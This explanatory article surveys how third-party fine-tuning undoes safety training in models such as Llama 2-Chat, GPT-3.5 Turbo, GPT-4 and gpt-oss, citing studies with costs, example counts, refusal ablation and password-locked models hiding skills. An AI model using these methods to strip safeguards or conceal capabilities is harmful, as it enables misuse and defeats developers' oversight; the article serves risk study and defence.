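# Third-party fine-tuning as a route to capabilities withheld at an AI model's release

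## What is withheld at release and what fine-tuning changes

Third-party fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model, on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, by someone other than the company that built it. Most fine-tuning is ordinary commercial work, such as training a model to find relevant passages in case law or write in a company's house style. But developers also release models with some capabilities held back, and fine-tuning a model for a customer's task can loosen those limits too, sometimes unintentionally. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, wrote in a policy brief that the customisation features large AI companies offer are "fundamentally at odds" with the guardrails in the underlying models.

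A withheld capability is something a released model does not do for its users. How much work a third party has to do to obtain it depends on why the model does not do it.

### Where the limits come from

A language model is a large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a weight as the strength of one connection between two of the model's processing units. Training adjusts these weights. One example of a language model is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI put online for anyone to download in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the model has about 117 billion weights, which take up 61 gibibytes and fit on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip.

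The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model processes a large body of text. For gpt-oss, this was trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of graphics-chip time, or about 240 years for one chip. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude from several earlier studies that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. Developers can also withhold knowledge at this stage by filtering the text, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss to remove harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

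Post-training then turns a text predictor into something people can use. During this stage, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason through problems in science, mathematics and code, to search the web and to run programs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. A third party who fine-tunes a model is doing more post-training, the stage where developers have recently made much of their progress, though usually with far less money and data.

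Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline certain requests, such as requests for illicit advice. It changes how the model responds without deleting what the model learned in pretraining.

### Refused, undeveloped or absent

A released model that gives no useful answer to a dangerous biology question may be refusing to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports OpenAI's own tests of gpt-oss-120b, which as released scored zero on one set of long-form biology questions because it declined to answer. After the team trained the model further, it outscored human experts on those questions. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains on their biology tests partly to the end of refusals and partly to added skill, so a zero caused by refusal is not evidence of inability. Where a model merely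 refuses, fine-tuning doesn't have to teach it any facts, only make an answer more probable than a refusal. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises an early experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight model for under $200 of computing.

The skill may instead be undeveloped. The model has the component abilities, but nobody trained it to combine them well, or ordinary prompting does not bring the skill out. Bringing out an ability that a model has but does not normally show is called elicitation. Fine-tuning can do this with a handful of examples, or it can train the model on the task at length, which takes more work. How much it gains depends on what the developer has already done. Wallace and colleagues did not expect dramatic shifts in the general capabilities of gpt-oss, since OpenAI had put it through extensive reinforcement training before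 release, so they looked for improvements in particular fields. Others can gain more by fine-tuning a model whose developer stopped early. Casper and colleagues point to work in which a small amount of fine-tuning, combined with longer reasoning at the time of use, raised a model's performance well above what was advertised, and they consider such untapped capabilities in open models poorly understood.

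The knowledge may also be absent from the model because the developer kept the relevant text out of pretraining. Fine-tuning then has to teach the subject itself, and the third party has to find the material to teach it from. The results depend heavily on how thoroughly the text was removed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering biohazard text out of pretraining made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning the capability by fine-tuning as the usual post-training methods did. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model that had gone through no such cut. Because about half the data in those datasets remained, this result does not show what happens when the knowledge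 is absent.

These categories overlap in practice, and a developer can use several at once, as OpenAI did when it both filtered biology text and trained refusals. A refusal alone also doesn't show why the model refused. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem with earlier open releases, whose developers estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model declined unsafe prompts. That rate describes only the model as released, which a determined attacker will modify.

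### How the training works

The most common method is supervised fine-tuning. The trainer collects pairs, each consisting of a prompt *x* and the answer *y* that the model ought to give, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Written as a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small, the objective is

L(Φ) = − Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P_Φ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Φ is the set of all the weights, yₜ is the *t*-th token of the wanted answer, and P is the probability the model gives that token after the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The first sum runs over the pairs and the second over the tokens in each answer. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the same objective without the minus sign, to be maximised. If the model gives a wanted token a probability of 1%, that token adds about 4.6 to the loss; at 90% it adds about 0.1. The procedure repeatedly calculates which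 direction of change in each weight would lower the total and takes a small step that way.

This formula applies equally to permitted and forbidden answers. A refusal is a string of tokens that the developer made probable through much the same kind of training, and later training on other answers can make it improbable again. Fine-tuning can also require little data. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and mentions improvements with 50 to 100.

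In reinforcement fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts and a grader, a program that scores the model's outputs, instead of example answers. The system samples several attempts at each prompt, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In principle, this lets people train a model on tasks they can check but could not do well themselves. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* states that a model that never succeeds at a task cannot improve at it this way, because no attempt scores higher than the rest. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, eight attempts will include at least one success in 57% of cases. If it succeeds 1% of the time, that figure falls to about 8%. Reinforcement fine-tuning therefore works much better for developing a weak skill than for adding missing knowledge, unless the model can get that knowledge from somewhere else, such as the web.

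With both methods, changing every weight of a large model means keeping records for each weight during training and ending up with a second file as big as the original. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way to avoid this. A layer of a model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. Hu and colleagues leave W unchanged and add the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that W becomes W + BA. If W has *d* rows and *k* columns, B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r*, the rank, is a small number the trainer chooses. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. Training then adjusts only A and B.

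A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 holds 67.1 million weights. At rank 16, LoRA's two added matrices, B and A, have 8,192 × 16 = 131,072 entries each, for a total of 262,144 parameters, or about 0.4% of the original. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that standard training keeps running averages for each weight it adjusts, whereas LoRA needs them only for the added parameters.

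Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model of 2020, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file saved for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. On the tasks they tried, the results were as good as those of full fine-tuning or better. The trainer can keep the add-on as a separate file or merge it into W, which produces an ordinary model that runs at normal speed. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes the same low-rank method for the company's commercial service, so outsiders are not the only ones who use it.

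A LoRA add-on of rank 16 can change a layer's output in only 16 independent directions. Hu and colleagues conjectured that adapting a trained model to a new task needs few such directions, and in their GPT-3 experiments a rank of one or two was often enough. They tested everyday language tasks, not the removal of safeguards, and they acknowledge that harder tasks need more trainable parameters. Changing a model's habit of refusing is probably easier with this method than supplying a body of knowledge the model lacks. Training the add-on still requires holding the whole frozen model in memory.

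### Two routes, and what the developer keeps

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model runs only on the servers of its developer or a partner, so third parties can change it only through a paid fine-tuning service, where they supply the data and the provider does the computing.

On the service route, the customer never holds the weights. A customer of OpenAI's service uploads a file of examples, OpenAI trains the model on them, and the customer receives a name for calling the new version. OpenAI can therefore inspect the training data and monitor the requests that later pass through its servers. It screens the data automatically before training, then tests the tuned model in 13 categories of harm, including illicit advice and self-harm, and blocks the model from use if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft runs similar checks on the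 models it hosts. A training job fails if the data contain harmful content above a set severity, and Microsoft also evaluates the finished model before the customer can deploy it.

Such checks are fallible, and several of the tampering studies that Casper and colleagues review were carried out through fine-tuning services. But a tuned model that gets past the checks stays on the provider's machines, and the provider can switch it off. OpenAI does this routinely, since tuned versions of a model stop working when the company retires the model they are based on. Its retirement timetable, *Deprecations*, gives 23 October 2026 as the last day for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service, and existing customers can start new jobs only before 6 January 2027. A partner can continue to offer fine-tuning for longer. In *Announcing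 extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, on Microsoft's Foundry blog, davevoutila (2026) told current customers that they could go on training those two OpenAI models there.

Almost all of this disappears with downloaded weights. The developer does not see the training data, the tuned model or its use. The filters that normally stand between user and model are separate programs, and whoever runs the model can leave them out. OpenAI attached a usage policy to gpt-oss, but it can hardly enforce the policy against people when it cannot see what they do. OpenAI concedes in the model card that attackers could fine-tune the model to get past refusals, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access.

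Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases of 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that was being downloaded more than three million times a month by early 2026. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Beijing group Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, that a developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but the correction reaches only the people who choose to adopt it. They call open release one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

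Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. They also note that once one person has made a harmful version, others can share it. One person may therefore pay for the training, while later users pay only for the hardware to run the model.

When a model's weights can be downloaded, the developer's only protection is whatever limits are in the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. In their view, work on tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights, can only hope to make undoing them sufficiently onerous. If they are right, the useful questions are which limits set at release survive training by someone else, how long they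 survive, and how much effort that person needs to remove them.

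## 2023: refusals removed for a few dollars

In mid-2023, the companies behind the leading language models considered refusal training a large part of what made them safe to release. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI's position was that models such as GPT-3.5 were not high-risk as long as the provider excluded high-risk uses in its guidelines, periodically assessed the potential for misuse and took reasonable steps to reduce it. Meta also invested heavily in safety training and adversarial testing of its chat model, Llama 2-Chat, before releasing the weights that year.

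The same companies were inviting customers to change their models. Meta's guide to Llama 2 suggested fine-tuning it for custom products, and OpenAI had just opened its fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. By January 2024, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon also offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to. Yet most safety work assumed that users could only prompt a fixed model. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) points out that Meta's paper on Llama 2 described the safety training in detail but didn't discuss the possibility that someone would train it away.

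### Ten examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured how further training by a user affects a model's refusals. They fine-tuned one closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and one open-weight model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded every answer against those policies from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5, the most harmful grade.

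The team then fine-tuned both models on 10, 50 or 100 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers, none of which appeared in the test. Ten pairs raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20 in fees. Llama 2-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten pairs and to 80.3% with fifty, and a hundred made no further difference. The ten-pair run on Llama adjusted the weights only five times. The original developers had used thousands or millions of examples for safety tuning.

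The training pairs did not contain the answers to the test requests. Stanford HAI's brief, by the same team, concludes that the fine-tuning broadly removed the guardrails, exposing what the model could already do, rather than adding new undesirable behaviour.

OpenAI's screening of training data did not stop any of these runs. Qi and colleagues got similar results from a small set of examples with no overtly harmful content, so scanning the data for harmful text could not be a complete defence.

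### Losing refusals by accident

A customer can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally, by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers commonly used to make models more helpful. After one pass through Alpaca, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2-Chat. With Dolly, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama 2-Chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rates are higher than in the first experiment because each dataset comes with its own standing instructions to the model. Training Llama 2-Chat to discuss pictures, using a third harmless dataset, raised its rate from 0% to 18.8%.

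These losses are much smaller than those from deliberate attacks, but the customer has no particular reason to look for them. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that tunes a model into a tutor for high-school students, trusts the original safety training, and ends up with a tutor that will produce content far outside its educational purpose. After harmless training, both models complied with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than with other harmful requests, so a company that spot-checked a few other topics could miss the problem.

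Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may forget some of its earlier training as it learns something new, or training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to decline requests. Mixing refusal examples into the Alpaca data only reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to between 20% and 22%, still far above its rate before fine-tuning.

The size of the accidental loss is hard to determine because the measurement is noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on Alpaca and Dolly, repeating each run five times and changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. They then counted how many of 440 unsafe instructions each version fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe in every case, but in the most extreme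 one, the same model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Scores also varied when the team tested a single model repeatedly, because a model's answers normally involve some chance.

Fraser and colleagues note that researchers usually run such experiments only once because of the computing cost. A gap as small as the one between Alpaca and Dolly on Llama 2-Chat, 16.1% against 12.1%, could therefore be due to chance. The jump from 1.8% to 88.8% after training on harmful examples is too large to be. Single measurements are least reliable for judging whether one harmless dataset or one precaution is somewhat safer than another, which is what a company would most want to know.

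Fraser and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning itself made the models less safe. They had one of the models answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then trained it on its own answers. It lost far less of its safety than it did when trained on the human-written answers. They infer that the damage comes mostly from new content or formats in the data rather than from the training process.

### Bigger models, and GPT-4

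Qi and colleagues had tested one small open model and one closed model that was not OpenAI's best. Their results left open whether other developers' safety training was harder to undo, and whether larger, more capable models would still refuse after fine-tuning. Other groups were already working on both questions.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight open chat models of 7 or 13 billion weights, from five organisations, on 100 harmful examples. This took about one hour on one graphics chip. They then tested the models on 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, subjects they had left out of the training data. Before fine-tuning, the models answered between 0% and 25.5% of such questions, and afterwards every one answered at least 98%. The training examples were all in English, but the modified 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat answered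 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. Its average score on six tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 55.8 to 55.1.

Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, the most capable open-weight model available when Meta released it, in all its sizes up to 70 billion weights. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on, and needed one graphics chip and less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data. The original 70-billion-weight model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the modified one refused 5. The modified model also almost entirely stopped refusing requests to reproduce copyrighted material, a category the training data did not include. Lermen and colleagues also tested how strong the original refusals were. On a different set of requests, a simple prompting trick reduced the unmodified models' refusal rates to between 35% and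 55%. Fine-tuning was far more effective than the trick, but the safety training it removed was weaker than a 95% refusal rate suggests.

In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), Zhan, Fang and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, on 340 examples. The model gave harmful answers to 4 of 59 test prompts before training and to 56 afterwards. It kept most of its ability, even though a weaker model without refusals had written the training answers. On five standard tests it stayed within about three percentage points of the original GPT-4, and it was far ahead of GPT-3.5 on most of them. The team put the total cost at under $245, including $135 for writing the prompts. The figure for the training itself, about $63, is a guess based on other OpenAI prices, because the company did not yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning to the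 public.

Zhan and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing, and the company began filtering some harmful prompts out of training data. Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023) report in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* that by December 2023 the filter was rejecting Zhan and colleagues' dataset. It also rejected the Pelrine team's own openly harmful datasets for GPT-4, but it accepted harmless data. After training on 100 examples of safe, helpful answers, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 71.2% of 520 test requests, up from 0.8%. The team measured both rates using a prompting aid that had almost no effect on the unmodified model. Another version, also trained only on harmless text, gave harmful answers to 80.8% of requests with the aid and 3.5% without it, so a customer who tested it with plain questions would have found it nearly as safe as before.

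Pelrine and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4 on more than 2,000 harmless examples mixed with 15 hostile to a well-known politician, and the resulting model disparaged that politician even when the question was neutral. They warn that such a small share could get into a company's data by accident, for instance from its users' conversations. The other new GPT-4 interfaces they tested, which let the model call outside programs and read uploaded documents, had weaknesses that did not involve training.

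| Study | Model | Training data | Reported cost | Harmful requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful examples | under $0.20 | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 7 billion weights | 10 harmful examples | not given | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | 8 open models, 7 or 13 billion weights | 100 harmful examples | 1 hour on one chip | 0–25.5% → 98–99.5% |
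| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat, 70 billion weights | unpublished harmful set | under $200 | 5% → 99.4% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 harmful examples | under $245 | 6.8% → 94.9% |
| Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-4 | 100 harmless examples | not given | 0.8% → 71.2% |

Percentages in different rows are not comparable, because each team used its own requests and its own definition of a harmful answer. For example, the rate for unmodified GPT-3.5 was 1.8% in Qi and colleagues' test and 63.7% in Pelrine and colleagues' test, which used the prompting aid. Comparing the before and after figures within a row is much more reliable.

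The price soon fell further for open models. *Badllama 3* (2024) describes removing the safety training from Meta's next generation, Llama 3, for less than $0.50 in the version with 8 billion weights and less than $2.50 in the version with 70 billion. The larger version took 45 minutes on a single chip. The result is an add-on file of under 100 megabytes, which can be shared with anyone who has a copy of the model. By the paper's estimate, removing safety training took hundreds of hours of chip time in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024.

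### Why a few examples are enough

The best-supported explanation is that safety training mostly shapes the first few words of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2-Chat with 7 billion weights began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then forced the base version of the model, which had been pretrained but not safety-trained, to begin its answers with a refusal phrase. The most effective of the five phrases they tried cut its harmfulness rate from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary writing that text beginning with an apology and a refusal seldom goes on to give the instructions, so safety training only had to make that opening likely.

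To check whether developers' safety training really works this way, the team compared the chat model with its base version token by token. At position *t* of a harmful answer *y* to a request *x*, they calculated

Dₜ = Σᵥ P_chat(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · log [ P_chat(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

where the sum runs over every token *v* that could come next. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every token the same probability and grows as their predictions move apart. In both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma it was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer is under way, in other words, the safety-trained model predicts the rest much as the base model would. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer themselves, the chat models' rate of harmful completions climbed from near zero to over 50%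 as the supplied part grew longer.

Qi, Panda and colleagues trace this to the training data, which gives the model little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers for safety training don't write ones that start by helping and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement training scores the model's own attempts, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, almost none contain a harmful passage to penalise.

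Fine-tuning on harmful examples exploits this weakness because improbable tokens add the most to the training loss, and in a refusal-trained model the most improbable tokens are the opening words of a compliant answer. The measured losses and adjustments were largest at the start of the answer. In one run with 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers from Llama 2-Chat rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

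If the problem is that safety training is shallow, deeper training should help. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal, and it often resisted prompting attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppresses unsafe tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. It also found that the method made models more resistant when someone supplies the answer's opening words. Fine-tuning is a harder test than prompting because it can also change the model's predictions for later tokens. Deeper refusals would probably take more training to remove, but the shallowness explanation doesn't imply that they would be permanent.

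A second explanation is that refusal depends on one simple feature inside the model. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found this in 13 open chat models. Suppressing the feature largely stopped the models refusing, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests. This finding made possible a method called refusal ablation, or abliteration, in which someone edits the weights so that the model can no longer express the feature. The method needs no harmful examples and no training in the ordinary sense.

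Work since 2024 suggests that refusal involves more than a single feature. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining for safety reasons or because a request is unclear, and finds a distinct internal direction for each. *Minionese* (2026) summarises research suggesting that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, and that an attack can suppress the refusal without removing the representation of harm. A model that has lost its refusals may therefore still represent a request as harmful but answer it anyway. None of this work suggests that refusals are hard to remove.

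### Compliance is not competence

An answer that contains no refusal can still be useless. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals mainly by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot fulfill your request". Arditi and colleagues, who used this technique alongside another, caution that it doesn't show whether an answer is coherent or harmful. In Qi and colleagues' 2023 study, GPT-4 graded the content of the answers, but on whether it broke a usage policy. Yang and colleagues had people rate the answers of one modified model, and the raters put 76% in the most harmful category. Nobody in these studies checked whether following the answers would have worked.

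Zhan and colleagues came closest, because they counted an answer as harmful only if it gave useful information. But some of their 59 prompts asked for things like an email promoting payday loans, which takes no rare expertise to write. Fraser and colleagues found that automatic graders can count harmless text as compliance. In one example, the grader marked a small Llama model's essentially innocuous answer as fulfilling a hate-speech request. As that model's compliance rose with further training, the average toxicity of its answers changed much less.

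The general ability tests show that removing refusals left the models about as capable as before. If a developer withheld a capability only by refusal, a third party who removes the refusals therefore gets whatever the original model could do. In 2023 that was not much in the most dangerous fields. Lermen and colleagues describe the scope for misusing the models of the time as limited, citing tests by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND on biological threats. They were concerned about later models, which they expected to be far more capable in fields such as hacking and biological weapons. They urged developers to evaluate the risks of fine-tuning before deciding whether to release a model's weights.

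## 2023 to 2026: how much skill fine-tuning adds

The 2023 experiments gave users access to abilities a model already had. Testing whether a third party can add an ability the model did not show at release is harder, because a model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may have it without showing it. In 2024, researchers from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and the University of Cambridge avoided this problem by building models whose hidden abilities they knew in advance.

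### Abilities hidden behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of tasks. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the skill. For example, the prompt may ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it may not include a French–English dictionary.

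The team trained open models with about 7 billion weights to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, usually one with 1 billion weights. Each finished model performed badly without the password, but its answers with the password showed that it still had the skill. The researchers then fine-tuned these locked models without the password and measured how much of the skill came back. They tested programming, competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

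On the tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Restoring performance on MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a worked solution. Training on one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. This usually worked even when the team had locked different areas behind different passwords, though those locks were weaker to begin with.

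Recovering the hidden abilities depended on good demonstrations. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models ended up better than that model but below their own hidden level, however many demonstrations they received. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of an evaluation Anthropic published in 2024, which looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The ability to explain errors in code was also hard to recover. Even after training on correct reference explanations, the models stayed far below their hidden level, probably because they couldn't imitate the explanations well.

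The team also tried to recover the skills without demonstrations, using only a check on whether each answer was right. In one version, they had the locked model attempt 640 problems, trained it on 64 of its best attempts, and repeated the cycle 50 times. This restored most of the hidden skill at writing code and explaining errors in it. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model that solved few problems, which left few correct answers to reinforce. The password still unlocked the mathematical skill, so failing to bring out an ability by reinforcement is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

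The locks might have been unusually easy to remove because the team had added them by fine-tuning. In a toy experiment with models of 18 million weights, locks built in from the start of training took two to four times as much data to undo, still a small amount. More seriously, the team had specifically trained the hidden skills to a high level, so those skills may have come back more readily than naturally hidden ones would. The experiments also covered only abilities that some prompt could already bring out, so they don't show whether fine-tuning can create a skill.

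### Measuring the gain in training compute

Test scores before and after fine-tuning are hard to compare across subjects, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten on a general-knowledge quiz may represent very different improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's original training computation to get the same improvement in score. If the original training used computation C, and an unimproved model would need C′ to match the improved model's score, then

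CEG = C′ / C

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model of about 6 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Training the base model took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. After fine-tuning, it beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time, although GPT-3's training had taken about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to multiplying the base model's training computation by at least about 20. The fine-tuning processed about 262 million tokens, which at six operations per weight for each token is about 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of the original training.

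Toolformer showed no significant gain on translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. Its gains on other tasks depend on the tools, since the training taught the model when to call a calculator, not how to do arithmetic. Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM fine-tuned on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, is a better example of added knowledge. On two difficult mathematics and science tests, the version with 8 billion weights outscored the original PaLM with 540 billion, a gain equivalent to making the model more than 67 times larger. On two easier tests, the gain was equivalent to making it about 5 times larger. Minerva's training took far more computing than Toolformer's, at about 710,000 chip-hours for the largest version, or 10% of what PaLM's training took.

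Davidson and colleagues analysed 14 techniques, some of which involved no training at all. Most improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The paper cites an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. At those fractions, fine-tuning would cost about $500,000 and $5,000, before paying for staff and data.

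The individual figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers, whose authors had reason to choose tests on which their methods did well. A very high gain can also mean that extra training computation barely helps on a particular test. One of their formulas gave Minerva a gain of 1,700 on the MATH test, and they say that some of that formula's results look implausibly high. They are more confident in the overall pattern, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also concludes that enhancements after pretraining can raise capabilities significantly at low cost. Davidson and colleagues recommend treating any measurement of a model's dangerous capabilities at release as a lower bound, and applying protective measures before the model reaches the level that would cause concern.

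### A fine-tuned GPT-4o

Commercial products show what third parties have achieved with larger budgets. In August 2024, the start-up Cosine announced Genie, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned for software engineering. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that Genie scored 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, the highest score at the time. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from public Python projects, and a system solves a problem if its code changes pass tests it has not seen. A week earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) had reported 33.2% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

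Some of the 10.6-point difference may come from the scaffold rather than from fine-tuning. A scaffold is a program that organises a model's work and lets it do things like search files and run code. OpenAI got its 33.2% with Agentless, the best public scaffold it tried, while Cosine used its own. On a smaller version of the benchmark, GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. Cosine published only Genie's final outputs and declined to give the benchmark's organisers a record of how Genie reached them.

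According to Cosine's *Technical Report*, the company trained Genie on billions of tokens, about 70% of them in JavaScript, Python and TypeScript. At OpenAI's list price of $25 per million tokens, each billion would cost $25,000. Cosine may have paid a different price, because it worked directly with OpenAI and, according to The Decoder, used a non-public version of GPT-4o. In *Introducing Genie, an AI software engineering model*, Cosine's chief executive, Pullen (2024), describes the data as the harder part. Pullen writes that the company spent just under a year building the dataset, because public code shows what engineers produced but not how they worked it out.

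Nearly all of that published code worked, so the first version of Genie had trained on few mistakes and was poor at recovering from its own. Cosine had this version attempt tasks with known solutions, then added its failures and their corrections to the next version's training data. Cosine needed far more data to improve the model's engineering than the few dozen examples that may be enough to change a model's tone or format.

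OpenAI's GPT-5, released a year later, overtook Genie by scoring 74.9% on the same benchmark without third-party fine-tuning. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark after auditing 27.6% of its problems, mostly ones that models often failed, and finding that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also warned that models may have seen the problems and their solutions in training. The 2024 scores are still useful for comparing systems of that year, but they are weak evidence of how well any of them would do on new work.

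### Training with a grader

In 2025, OpenAI began offering reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on the service it is now closing. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, early customers used this method successfully to turn instructions into working code, extract facts into a fixed format, and apply complicated rules. A program or another model can score the answers to each of these tasks.

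VentureBeat relayed several results that OpenAI had highlighted. Accordance AI improved accuracy on tax analysis by 39%, and the legal software company Harvey improved its score for extracting citations by 20%. At Ambience Healthcare, the tuned model assigned medical codes 12 points better than physicians. These figures don't show how much the training added, because the first two are percentage improvements with no starting score and the third compares the model with people instead of with the untuned o4-mini. *OpenAI Agent RFT 2026* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives scores from before and after training for a content-moderation model from the company SafetyKit, which rose from 86% to 90%, but this comes from a consultancy's summary, not from the company that did the training.

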